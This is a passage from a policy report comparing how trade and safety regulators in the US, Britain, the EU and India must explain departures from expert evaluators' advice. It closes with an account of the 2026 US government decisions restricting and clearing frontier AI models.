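If the president departs from the USITC's recommendation or takes no action, Congress can put the recommendation into effect by passing a joint resolution within 90 days of receiving his explanation. The president must then proclaim the recommended action within 30 days. Congress can do this whether the president's action is weaker or stronger than the recommended one, so in the quartz case it could have replaced the 50% rate with the milder remedy that the USITC recommended.

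Congress's power to overrule the president was much stronger before 1984. Until then, it could do so by a concurrent resolution, which needed a majority of the members present and voting in each house and did not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes" to cancel executive decisions. The following year Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

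A president can veto a joint resolution, and he is unlikely to sign one that reverses a decision he made less than three months earlier. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses, which would be very hard to get on a question such as the tariff on countertops.

Even so, the override gives the explanation a purpose that it lacks in India. Members of Congress receive the president's reasons at the start of a fixed period for acting, and they can vote for a complete alternative without having to design a tariff themselves. If a simple majority were enough to override him, the president would have good reason to write a persuasive explanation. Because he can veto an override, the main pressure on him is political embarrassment.

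### How closely do courts review the president?

US courts check whether the president had the power to act, but they will not examine whether his reasons were good. The leading case arose from a 1980 USITC finding that imports of prepared and preserved mushrooms were injuring American producers or threatening to. The USITC recommended three years of quotas, but the president, who accepted the finding, imposed extra duties instead. Maple Leaf Fish, a Canadian importer of frozen battered mushrooms, argued that the USITC had really studied canned mushrooms, which made up 97% of the imports, and had no proper basis for including frozen ones.

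The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US trade cases, rejected the challenge. In *Maple Leaf Fish Co. v. United States*, Davis (1985) wrote that a court can intervene only if the president clearly misread the statute, committed a significant procedural violation or acted outside his delegated powers. It cannot review his findings of fact or his motives. Davis reasoned that safeguards affect foreign relations and that Congress had given the president very broad discretion. Davis applied the same limits to the USITC's findings because they exist to help the president decide.

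Maple Leaf did not complain about the switch from quotas to duties, so the court did not have to decide how well a president must explain a departure. But if a court cannot examine a president's motives, it can hardly judge whether his explanation was sincere or convincing. An importer could perhaps argue that a president who sent Congress no reasons at all committed a significant procedural violation.

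The best support for that argument is Judge Wilson Cowen's separate opinion in the mushroom case, which was about the USITC. The government had claimed that courts need only check that the USITC had made a finding, whatever its reasoning. Cowen disagreed. Because the statute required the USITC to report the basis for its finding, he thought the report had to let the president, the parties and the public understand its reasoning. The president's duty to explain a difference "in detail" is at least as explicit. But Cowen was one judge of three, and courts are more reluctant to supervise a president than an agency.

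The Federal Circuit applied the mushroom test again in a dispute over solar panels. Trump had imposed a 30% safeguard tariff in 2018, due to fall to 15% in its fourth year. The Trade Representative exempted two-sided panels in June 2019 but tried to end the exemption within months. Lawsuits kept the first attempt from taking effect, and a court blocked the second. In October 2020 the president ended the exemption by proclamation and raised the fourth-year rate to 18%.

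Solar companies argued that the president's power to "modify" a safeguard only let him loosen it. The trade court agreed and set aside Trump's proclamation, but Stark (2023), in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. US*, reversed that decision. He asked only whether the president had clearly misread the law. The companies also pointed out that the law required a finding that the industry "has made" a positive adjustment to competition, whereas Trump had found only that it "has begun to make" one. Stark considered the difference too small to matter.

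The USITC had reported that the exemption was likely to have significant effects on prices and trade, so Trump was not rejecting expert advice in this case. But Stark noted that a president changing a safeguard is not limited to the changes that the USITC or the industry has proposed. Much also depends on who makes the decision, since importers went to court and stopped the Trade Representative from ending the exemption, but lost when the president ended it.

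The companies asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the Supreme Court had undermined the mushroom test in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. They said the test gave the president "largely unchecked power" to decide how far his own authority extends. Stark (2024), in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. US*, left the question for another case because he would have reached the same result without deference. If a later court abandons the test, judges will decide for themselves what the safeguard law means. They still might not be able to examine the president's motives, since the companies' objection was about how to interpret statutes.

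American producers who want protection have fared no better than importers. Under a separate law on import surges from China, President George W. Bush refused to restrict certain Chinese goods, concluding that restrictions were "not in the national economic interest". The company Motion Systems asked the courts to check whether he had a sufficient basis for that conclusion. It lost in the Federal Circuit and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Clement, Keisler and colleagues opposed the request on the government's behalf in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

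Courts have been much less deferential about whether the president has a power at all. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump replaced them with a 10% global tariff under another section of the Trade Act. In May the trade court found that unlawful too, but granted relief only to Washington state and two companies (Hawkins, *Trade court rules Trump's replacement tariffs illegal*, 2026). The Federal Circuit then suspended that ruling during the appeal and signalled that the government would probably win, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026).

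Those tariffs did not depend on a USITC recommendation, so the cases do not change the rules on departing from one. An importer of quartz cannot use the argument that won in February, because Congress has clearly given the president power to impose safeguards. If the importer's only complaint is that the president had poor reasons for choosing 50% instead of 40%, it will probably lose.

### US import bans: "policy reasons" without an explanation

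Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 covers unfair practices in importing, including patent infringement. Under it, the USITC can go beyond advising and order customs officers to exclude the infringing products. The order becomes final after 60 days unless the president disapproves it "for policy reasons", in which case it has no force. Presidents have delegated this power to the Trade Representative.

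Section 337 is therefore an override rule, and a president who misses the deadline ends up with the ban.

On 4 June 2013 the USITC found that Apple had infringed a Samsung patent, and it banned imports of some older iPhones and iPads. The Trade Representative, Michael Froman, disapproved the ban on 3 August. It was the first disapproval since 1987 and the sixth ever, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

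Froman explained his decision in a letter to the USITC's chairman, which the World Intellectual Property Organization has republished. Samsung's patent was essential to a technical standard, so companies that followed the standard could not easily avoid using it. Owners of such patents often promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Froman worried that an owner could break the spirit of that promise by threatening an import ban to obtain a higher price, a tactic called "patent hold-up". He also recognised the risk that a manufacturer could use the patent and refuse to pay a fair royalty. He based his decision on how a ban would affect competition in the US economy and American consumers.

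Froman rejected the result without reopening the USITC's legal analysis or findings, which he considered outside the scope of a policy review. He also pointed out in his letter that Samsung, the losing side, could continue to pursue its rights in court.

The letter leaves a large gap in explaining this particular decision, though. Froman relied on a policy statement from the Justice Department and the patent office, which allowed import bans in some cases, such as when a manufacturer refused to pay a fair royalty. Apple and Samsung disagreed strongly about the facts. Froman did not state whether Apple had refused to pay or Samsung had demanded too much, so readers could not tell why the policy counted against this ban. He did tell the USITC to make explicit findings on hold-up in future cases, which would give a later Trade Representative more findings to base a decision on and make a vague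 explanation harder to defend.

Six days after the disapproval, the USITC found that Samsung had infringed two Apple patents and banned some Samsung devices. Froman let that ban take effect in October. He again issued a public statement, which described enforcing patents at the border as an important national interest. Because he gave reasons in both cases, people could compare them, which mattered because he had spared an American company and then allowed a ban on its Korean rival.

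The law did not require either explanation. The Federal Circuit had considered the point in 1985, after President Reagan disapproved a ban on "gray market" batteries, which are genuine but imported outside the manufacturer's chosen channels. Reagan wrote that the Treasury and Commerce departments were still collecting information on such imports and that the ban might look like a change of policy. Duracell, which had won the ban, argued that his real objection was legal rather than one of policy, because he disagreed with the USITC's reading of trademark law.

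In *Duracell Inc v. US International Trade Commission*, Smith (1985) dismissed the appeal because the court had no power to hear it. Companies may appeal against the commission's final determinations, but this one never became final because President Reagan disapproved it. In case a higher court disagreed, Smith added that Duracell would lose anyway, because Section 337 did not require the president to "articulate or detail" his reasons. It was enough that Reagan had acted in time, said that he was acting for policy reasons and given reasons other than the merits of the case.

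Smith held that a president need not give detailed reasons, yet he relied on Reagan's stated reasons to conclude that the decision was lawful. If a president wrote only "for policy reasons," a court could not test an argument like Duracell's, and the limit that Congress put on the power would depend on the president's own description of what he was doing.

### Britain's Trade Remedies Authority

Britain needed its own trade investigator after leaving the European Union. The Trade Remedies Authority, which began work in June 2021, investigates dumping, subsidies and import surges at arm's length from ministers, then makes a recommendation to the trade secretary.

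Unlike India's DGTR, the Authority applies an "economic interest test" when it decides what to recommend. The test compares the benefit of a measure to British producers with the cost to the companies and consumers who buy the goods. In India, that kind of judgement is the finance ministry's most likely reason for refusing a duty. A British minister who rejects a recommendation because of the cost to users is therefore disagreeing with the Authority's published assessment, which readers can compare with the minister's reasons.

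The Taxation (Cross-border Trade) Act 2018 originally let the minister either accept the Authority's recommendation or reject it on public-interest grounds. A minister who rejected it had to give the House of Commons a statement of the reasons. As in the United States, the explanation goes mainly to the legislature. Unlike the US safeguard law, the British Act gives MPs no special procedure for bringing the rejected recommendation into force.

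Companies can also ask the Authority to reconsider many of its decisions and, if they are still unhappy, appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. They can appeal some ministerial decisions there too. Although these are appeals in law, the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review. It can quash an unlawful decision and send it back, but it does not set the tariff.

### The steel safeguards of 2021

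The Authority's first major dispute with ministers came within weeks of its launch. Britain had inherited EU safeguards on 19 categories of steel, which were due to expire on 30 June 2021. The Authority recommended keeping them for ten categories and ending them for the other nine, where it had not found both the rise in imports and the likely injury that the law required.

Steel companies warned that they would lose business to imports diverted from other protected markets. The trade secretary, Liz Truss, wanted to keep protection for some of the nine categories, but by law she had to accept or reject the recommendation as a whole. Accepting it would end protection for all nine, while rejecting it would put protection for the other ten at risk.

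On the day the safeguards were due to expire, the government changed the law through regulations, which ministers can make under powers Parliament has already given them. Truss could then follow the Authority's recommendations on ten categories, extend five of the disputed ones for a year and let the remaining four lapse.

The episode gives fair reason to doubt that a recommendation can constrain a determined government, because the government had designed the system itself and rewrote it at the first serious disagreement. But the original rule was also badly designed. It did not let Truss accept the parts of the recommendation she agreed with and explain why she rejected the rest. If it had, she would have had less reason to change the law in a hurry.

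A year later, ministers had to decide whether to keep protecting the five categories. The government had by then taken over the reconsideration from the Authority. In June 2022 Anne-Marie Trevelyan, Truss's successor, extended the protection for two more years. She told MPs that the decision departed from Britain's obligations under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and defended it as in the national interest.

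The planned extension had already caused trouble inside the government. Lord Geidt, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's adviser on ministerial conduct, resigned that month after Johnson sought his advice on steel measures that might break those obligations, although ministers are supposed to comply with international law. Having to justify the decision publicly did not stop Trevelyan from making it, but it led her to make an unusually frank admission that opponents and foreign governments could use.

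The Finance (No. 2) Act 2023 later gave ministers more room, in trade cases generally, to depart from the Authority's recommendations if they think the public interest requires it. Truss had to accept or reject a recommendation as a whole, but a minister can now reject only the part they object to. This makes departures easier and should also make them easier to understand.

The steel safeguards continued until 30 June 2026. Ministers could not extend them again as safeguards because they had reached the eight-year maximum under WTO rules, counting from when the EU introduced them in 2018.

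The British changes gave the minister more choices, whereas India's 2023 amendment targeted appeals.

### The European Union

The European Commission carries out the EU's trade investigations and decides whether to impose duties. It must first show a draft decision to a committee of member states, which can block the draft if enough of them vote against it. No outside evaluator makes recommendations to the Commission, so EU law has no special rule for departing from them.

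The EU relies instead on Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires legal acts to state their reasons. The EU courts have interpreted this to mean that the reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for judges to review it. In an anti-dumping case, the Commission must explain its findings on dumping and injury, and must also consider whether a duty would be against the interest of the Union as a whole, including companies that use the product. Its findings and its policy judgement therefore appear in one document.

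A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision that affects it closely enough. Disappointed producers can do this as well as exporters. In 2017 the Commission ended an investigation into hot-rolled steel from Serbia without imposing a duty. Eurofer, the European steel producers' association, was able to challenge that decision in court, although it lost. If a company wins, the court annuls the decision but does not set a duty itself. The Commission then has to put matters right, usually by reopening the case.

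The arrangement avoids much of India's argument over which official makes the determination. Its weakness is that the published reasons would probably give only the final view if investigators favoured a duty and their superiors did not.

### The minimum under WTO rules

WTO members, including India, must follow the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Article 12 requires them to give public notice of preliminary and final determinations, whether for or against a duty. The notice, or a separate report, must set out in enough detail the findings and conclusions on the important issues of fact and law. When a government imposes a final duty, it must also give its reasons, including why it accepted or rejected the relevant arguments of exporters and importers.

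Article 13 requires countries with anti-dumping laws to have courts, tribunals or other procedures that can promptly review final determinations. These must be independent of the authority that made the determination. The article does not require an appeal on the merits, so a country can comply by offering something closer to judicial review.

Both articles do more for foreign exporters than for domestic producers. The Agreement is meant to stop governments using anti-dumping duties as disguised protectionism, and Article 9 lets a government choose not to impose a duty even when it has proof of dumping and injury. The specific requirement to give reasons for a final measure does not apply if the government adopts no measure. A government could also argue that it satisfies Article 13 by allowing appeals against its investigator's findings, which is roughly the arrangement India wanted from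 its 2023 amendment.

An Indian producer would therefore struggle to rely on these rules if the government refused a duty, and it could not bring a WTO case itself because only governments can. Safeguards have their own agreement, which requires a published report with reasoned conclusions but contains no equivalent of Article 13.

Any stronger duty to explain a refusal has to come from national law. Congress and the British Parliament wrote one into their safeguard and trade remedy laws, and in India a tribunal imposed one.

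| System | Who recommends | Who decides | What the decision-maker must explain | To whom | Who can appeal | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safeguards (section 201) | USITC | President | Any action, with detailed reasons for a departure or for doing nothing | Congress | Importers, on very narrow grounds | Congress can adopt the recommendation by joint resolution; a court can set aside an unlawful action |
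| US import bans (section 337) | USITC, whose order stands unless the president disapproves it | President, acting through the Trade Representative | No detailed reasons, but the decision must be for policy reasons | The USITC receives notice | Nobody, if the president disapproves the ban | None under section 337; the patent owner can still sue in court |
| Britain | Trade Remedies Authority | Trade secretary | Reasons for rejecting a recommendation | House of Commons | Affected companies, to the Upper Tribunal | The tribunal can quash the decision and send it back |
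| European Union | European Commission | European Commission, unless member states block it | Reasons for the whole decision | The public, in the published decision | Companies that the decision affects closely enough, to the General Court | The court can annul the decision |
| India | DGTR | Finance ministry | Reasons for refusing a duty, according to the customs tribunal; higher courts have not settled the point | The producer | Disputed since the 2023 amendment; producers can still petition a High Court | Usually a remand |

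## Must governments answer expert advice on safety?

In several areas of safety, governments must explain why they reject expert advice. US law requires this for advice on air pollution, nuclear weapons plants and transport accidents. The European Union has a similar rule for medicines, and an EU court has held that an authority rejecting a scientific opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The main exception is American drug regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration can reject its advisers' votes without explaining why.

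These laws are a closer precedent for frontier AI models than trade law is, because safety evaluators, like AI testers, assess how dangerous something is. Trade investigators measure economic injury to an industry.

### Air pollution limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants such as ozone, and must review them every five years. Its evaluator, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, is a group of independent scientists that Congress established in 1977. The committee recommends limits to the head of the EPA, who makes the decision.

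Section 307(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA, when it proposes a limit, to summarise or refer to the committee's relevant findings, recommendations and comments. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from a recommendation, the agency must explain why, as the United States Court of Appeals noted in one of its *American Trucking* rulings. The agency must give a similar explanation with the final rule.

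The duty applies whether the EPA's limit is stricter or weaker than the committee recommended. Because the EPA must give its reasons when it proposes a rule, companies, states and health groups can challenge them before the rule is final. After the EPA issues the final rule, they generally have 60 days to ask a court to review it. Asking the EPA to reconsider does not delay the rule, according to the Act's judicial review provisions in the U.S. Code.

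The EPA also has fewer acceptable reasons for rejecting advice than India's finance ministry has. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider costs when it sets these limits, so it cannot reject a recommended ozone limit on the grounds that power stations would have to spend more. It has to base its reasons on the evidence of harm and how much protection is enough.

In *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, a report for Congress, McCarthy (2007) described the committee as "sharply critical" of several EPA decisions. One dispute concerned fine particles, which people breathe deep into their lungs. The committee recommended lowering the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to between 13 and 14, but in 2006 the EPA kept it at 15.

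States, health groups and environmental groups challenged that decision in *American Farm Bureau Federation v EPA* (2009). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the EPA had not adequately explained why a limit of 15 would protect people from short-term exposure or protect children and other vulnerable groups. The court sent the limit back to the EPA for reconsideration but left it in force. In December 2012 the EPA lowered it to 12, which was stricter than the committee had originally recommended. By then the EPA had new leadership and more research, so the ruling may not have been the main cause.

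The decision in that case was more lenient than the advice, and the challengers won. An organisation can sue on behalf of members who breathe the polluted air, and a state can sue to protect its residents. Standing is therefore much less of a problem in air pollution cases than it would be in a case about the release of a dangerous AI model.

The EPA has more freedom when the committee's advice mixes science with policy. In 2008 it set the ozone limit at 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had recommended between 0.060 and 0.070. In *Mississippi v EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the health-based limit. The judges indicated that the EPA would have needed a better scientific answer if the committee had concluded on scientific grounds that 0.070 was likely to cause harm. But the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation rested on science and how much on a judgement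 about acceptable risk, so the EPA could respond with its own policy judgement. An evaluator that wants courts to give weight to its advice therefore has good reason to state its findings separately from its recommendation.

The EPA lost the part of the case about a second ozone limit, which protects crops, forests and other aspects of public welfare. According to Justia's *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the court remanded that limit because the agency had not determined what level of protection was needed. The EPA set a new limit in 2015 and lost again in 2019, partly because it had used a three-year average without adequately explaining how this fitted with committee advice based on a single year.

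A court may not need a special rule about expert advice to find an agency's explanation inadequate. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's refusal to limit five-minute bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can set off asthma attacks. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1998), the court accepted the EPA's analysis, which implied that thousands of people with asthma would react to the bursts each year. It found, however, that the agency had failed to explain why this was not a public health problem. The EPA did not adopt a short-term limit until 2010.

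An administration can also reduce the number of departures it has to explain by appointing scientists to the committee who already agree with it, which makes the duty in section 307(d)(3) of little use. The EPA dismissed all the members in 2021, under President Biden, and dismissed their successors in January 2025, under President Trump.

### Nuclear weapons plants

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the US energy secretary, whose department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants. Under the U.S. Code, the board investigates dangerous events and practices and recommends specific measures to protect public health and safety. The secretary decides whether to adopt these measures.

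The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out an unusually detailed procedure for disagreement:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation with its findings and supporting data. The secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final recommendation, publishes it and invites public comments.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to publish a response that accepts or rejects the recommendation in whole or in part. The public can comment on this too.
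4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it.
5. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and send it to six congressional committees.

The board's chance to answer a rejection is the most useful part of this procedure. The board can correct a misunderstanding or drop a weak point before the secretary makes the final decision. If it repeats its advice, the secretary has to justify the rejection to people who have already read the board's reply.

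A secretary who accepts a recommendation must also send the board a plan within 90 days and carry it out within a year, or tell Congress why it will take longer. Without these deadlines, a secretary could avoid explaining a rejection by accepting the recommendation and then doing nothing. If the secretary decides that the budget makes carrying out a recommendation impracticable, or that doing so would affect the department's ability to meet its annual weapons stockpile requirements, the secretary must report that to the president and Congress.

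A separate procedure applies to an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The board sends its recommendation to the president and the energy secretary at the same time. The secretary advises the president, who decides whether to accept it. The board must promptly publish the recommendation and send it to the same congressional committees, and the president must promptly give those committees his decision and reasons. The law does not set a number of days for any of these steps.

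The duties to publish do not apply to classified information. This exception limits only public disclosure, so the secretary and the president must still report to Congress.

Neither the board nor people who live near a plant can use the section on recommendations to ask a judge to overturn a rejection. The pressure on the secretary comes from publicity and from congressional committees, some of which control the department's budget.

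### Transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot make safety rules for airlines or railways. Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB sends them. The secretary must state whether they intend to adopt all, part or none of it, and must give a timetable for whatever they plan to adopt and detailed reasons for refusing the rest.

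The NTSB must put each recommendation and reply in a free online database. Since 2010 the secretary has also had to send Congress an annual report on recommendations about airlines. The report lists the recommendations refused in the past year, with reasons, and the measures the department has promised but not finished. If the department has missed one of its own deadlines, the secretary must explain why.

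This rule is simpler than the one for nuclear weapons plants. The secretary does not have to reconsider a refusal after hearing the NTSB's response, and section 1135 gives accident victims and their families no right to appeal. The section also binds only the secretary, although the NTSB sends many of its recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and state governments.

This simplicity has advantages, though. The secretary has to answer every recommendation, so he or she cannot refuse one by staying silent, as India's finance ministry did when it let its three-month deadline pass. Anyone can also compare years of recommendations and replies without going to court or asking for a file.

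### An antibiotic ban in the European Union

The three US laws require reasons but do not specify how strong the evidence behind them must be. An EU court did specify this in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared it would encourage resistant bacteria, which could spread to people and make related medicines less effective.

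In July 1998 the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that the use of virginiamycin did not pose an immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned it as a feed additive across the EU anyway. The Council did not wait for another scientific group's report on antibiotic resistance, which was due in mid-1999, according to the case note *Precautionary principle*.

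Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban and to suspend it until the case was over. The court's president refused to suspend the ban, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court held that the Council could depart from the committee's opinion if it gave specific reasons for disagreeing with its findings. Those reasons had to be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the opinion. The Council could ask the same committee for another opinion or rely on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it disagreed with only part of the opinion, it could still use the rest.

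Pfizer lost on every ground, including its complaint that the Council had not given adequate reasons, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). The Council had used parts of the committee's own analysis and reports from national and international bodies that recommended phasing out such antibiotics. The court also applied the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have fully proved it, as long as the risk is more than hypothetical.

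In a passage quoted by Weimer and Pisani, the court explained that experts should not have the final word because scientists have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". The Council could therefore decide how much risk Europeans should accept, but it needed good evidence to dispute the committee's assessment of the risk.

This test works well for disputed findings. It is less helpful when an authority accepts the experts' findings but tolerates less risk than they do, because no scientific study can settle that disagreement. The authority should explain its choice, but it would be odd to demand a laboratory result to support it.

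Governments also face limits when they are more lenient than evaluators advise. In a May 2026 letter to the EU's food safety authority (*Letter to EFSA*, 2026), PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, argues that recent court rulings require the Commission to ensure that any risk-reduction measures it attaches to a pesticide approval are scientifically validated. If that is right, the Commission would struggle to answer a serious warning by approving the pesticide with an untested condition.

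The Commission also cannot always escape the duty by failing to ask for advice. A case note, *Mowi Poland v European Commission* (2026), discusses a judgment on a binding 96-hour limit on how long food could be chilled and held before processing. The Commission had set the limit without first consulting the food safety authority, although the parent regulation required it to. The court ruled against the limit, treating consultation as a condition of the Commission's power to act where a measure depends on scientific assessment.

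### Medicines in Europe and the United States

For medicines that need EU-wide approval, the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion and the European Commission decides. Article 10 of Regulation 726/2004 gives the Commission 15 days from receiving the opinion to draft a decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" (European Union, 2022).

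The Commission sends the draft to the applicant and the member states, which normally have 22 days to comment. If their comments raise important scientific questions that the agency has not addressed, the application goes back to the agency. The Commission makes its final decision after a committee of member states gives an opinion.

The Commission must explain itself whether it refuses a medicine the agency recommended or approves one the agency advised against, but it has less freedom to approve. It must refuse a medicine if the applicant has not properly shown its quality, safety or efficacy, so it could not approve an unproven drug because the manufacturer needed the revenue. The regulation also requires the reasons for every refusal to be public. But Article 10 guarantees the explanation of a departure only to the applicant and member states, which could leave patients without a full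 account of why the Commission approved a medicine against the agency's advice.

The agency's committee had recommended against renewing the approval of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2024 the Commission, instead of overriding that opinion, sent it back and asked the committee to look at more evidence. The committee reached the same conclusion, and the Commission followed it in 2025. Sending the case back let the committee consider the patients' evidence again, but it also kept the drug on the market for months after the experts had advised against renewal.

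The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sought to repeal and replace the whole regulation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a difficult question about a drug or medical device, but FDA regulations leave the final decision to the agency. After a committee advises on a drug, the law gives officials 90 days to notify the affected people of the final decision or explain why there is none. Officials must also document their reasons for the decision, but the law does not require them to address the committee's arguments or explain why they departed from its vote.

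If the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting an advisory committee, Congress requires it to summarise in the approval letter why it did not consult one. The agency has no comparable duty to explain why it rejected a committee's advice.

The best-known recent departure concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered whether the one apparently successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned.

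The FDA published its reasons although it had no duty to. The problem was that the committee had not voted on whether a reduction in plaques was a good enough basis for approval. A procedure like the nuclear board's would have let the committee respond to that argument before the decision became final.

### How often do agencies reject the advice?

Two studies have measured how often the FDA follows its advisory committees: Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, and Daval, Teng, Russo and colleagues (2023), *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*. The NTSB itself counts how many of its recommendations are adopted.

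| Source | Sample | Advice followed | Direction of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 FDA committee meetings with votes, 2008–2015 | 78% | The FDA was stricter in 75% of its departures |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 votes on drugs, 2010–2021 | 88% | The FDA approved after 33% of votes against approval, and did not approve after 3% of votes in favour |
| NTSB | More than 14,000 recommendations since 1967 | More than 80% | The count does not classify departures by direction |

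The two FDA studies seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that when the agency departed from its advisers' recommendations, it was usually stricter than they were, whereas Daval and colleagues found that it was much more likely to overrule a vote against approval than a vote in favour. Part of the difference is probably because the studies covered different years and Zhang and colleagues included medical devices as well as drugs.

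The results also depend on how long researchers follow each drug. The FDA might turn down a drug soon after a favourable vote, ask for more data and approve it two years later. A researcher who looks at the first decision would record that the FDA was stricter than its advisers, while one who looks only at the eventual outcome would record agreement and miss a delay that mattered to patients who needed the drug.

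The share of votes that the FDA follows can also hide a fall in how often it seeks advice. Daval and colleagues found that the agency's drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An agency that consults its advisers less often has fewer opportunities to reject their advice.

The NTSB's figure needs even more caution because it is a poor measure of how the transportation secretary behaves. It covers everyone the board advises, including companies and state governments that have no duty to reply under section 1135. The board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and it can accept an alternative to the measure it recommended.

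None of these figures shows whether a duty to explain caused agencies to depart from advice less often. The FDA has no such duty and follows its committees at roughly the rate at which recipients adopt the NTSB's recommendations, but this comparison is very weak evidence. The FDA tends to consult committees about difficult cases, where disagreement is more likely. An accident board can also raise its adoption rate by recommending only what it expects recipients to accept.

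Comparing the same agency before and after it had a duty to reply would give better evidence, but the NTSB is a poor case for this. Congress required the transportation secretary to reply to the board in January 1975, in the same law that made the board independent of the Department of Transportation. If the department began to follow more of the board's advice after that, researchers would have trouble telling which change was responsible.

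## What reasons did the US government give for restricting and clearing AI models in 2026?

The US government gave the public very little explanation for its decisions on frontier models in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and approved a wider release in July. The government did not publish any evaluator's recommendation on these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it departed from one.

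| Date | Decision | How the government made it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Private letter from the commerce secretary | National security |
| 26 June | Allow some US organisations to use Mythos 5 | Permission that Anthropic announced | None reported |
| Late June | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Request that OpenAI announced | Advanced capabilities, according to an unnamed source |
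| 30 June | Lift the restrictions on both Anthropic models | Letter from the commerce secretary | None reported |
| July | Allow the wider release of GPT-5.6 | Informal approval | None reported |

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for that version on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the review voluntary.

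The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would determine when a model was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

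The order does not require anyone to recommend whether a developer should release a model. The NSA director's determination only classifies the model, and the order does not specify what should happen when the 30 days end. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It also warned that the process could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short.

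Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under section 5(c), which is standard wording in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot rely on it to demand reasons or a hearing.

The promise not to require licences, in section 3(c), applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences, and used it against Anthropic ten days later.

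### The instruction to stop publishing

The order does not mention CAISI, although it lists the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the officials to consult. In the week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The report, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies.

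White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She gave no reason for the halt in the passage the newspaper quoted. The unnamed sources described a struggle over who should control testing. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI had argued for preserving CAISI's role.

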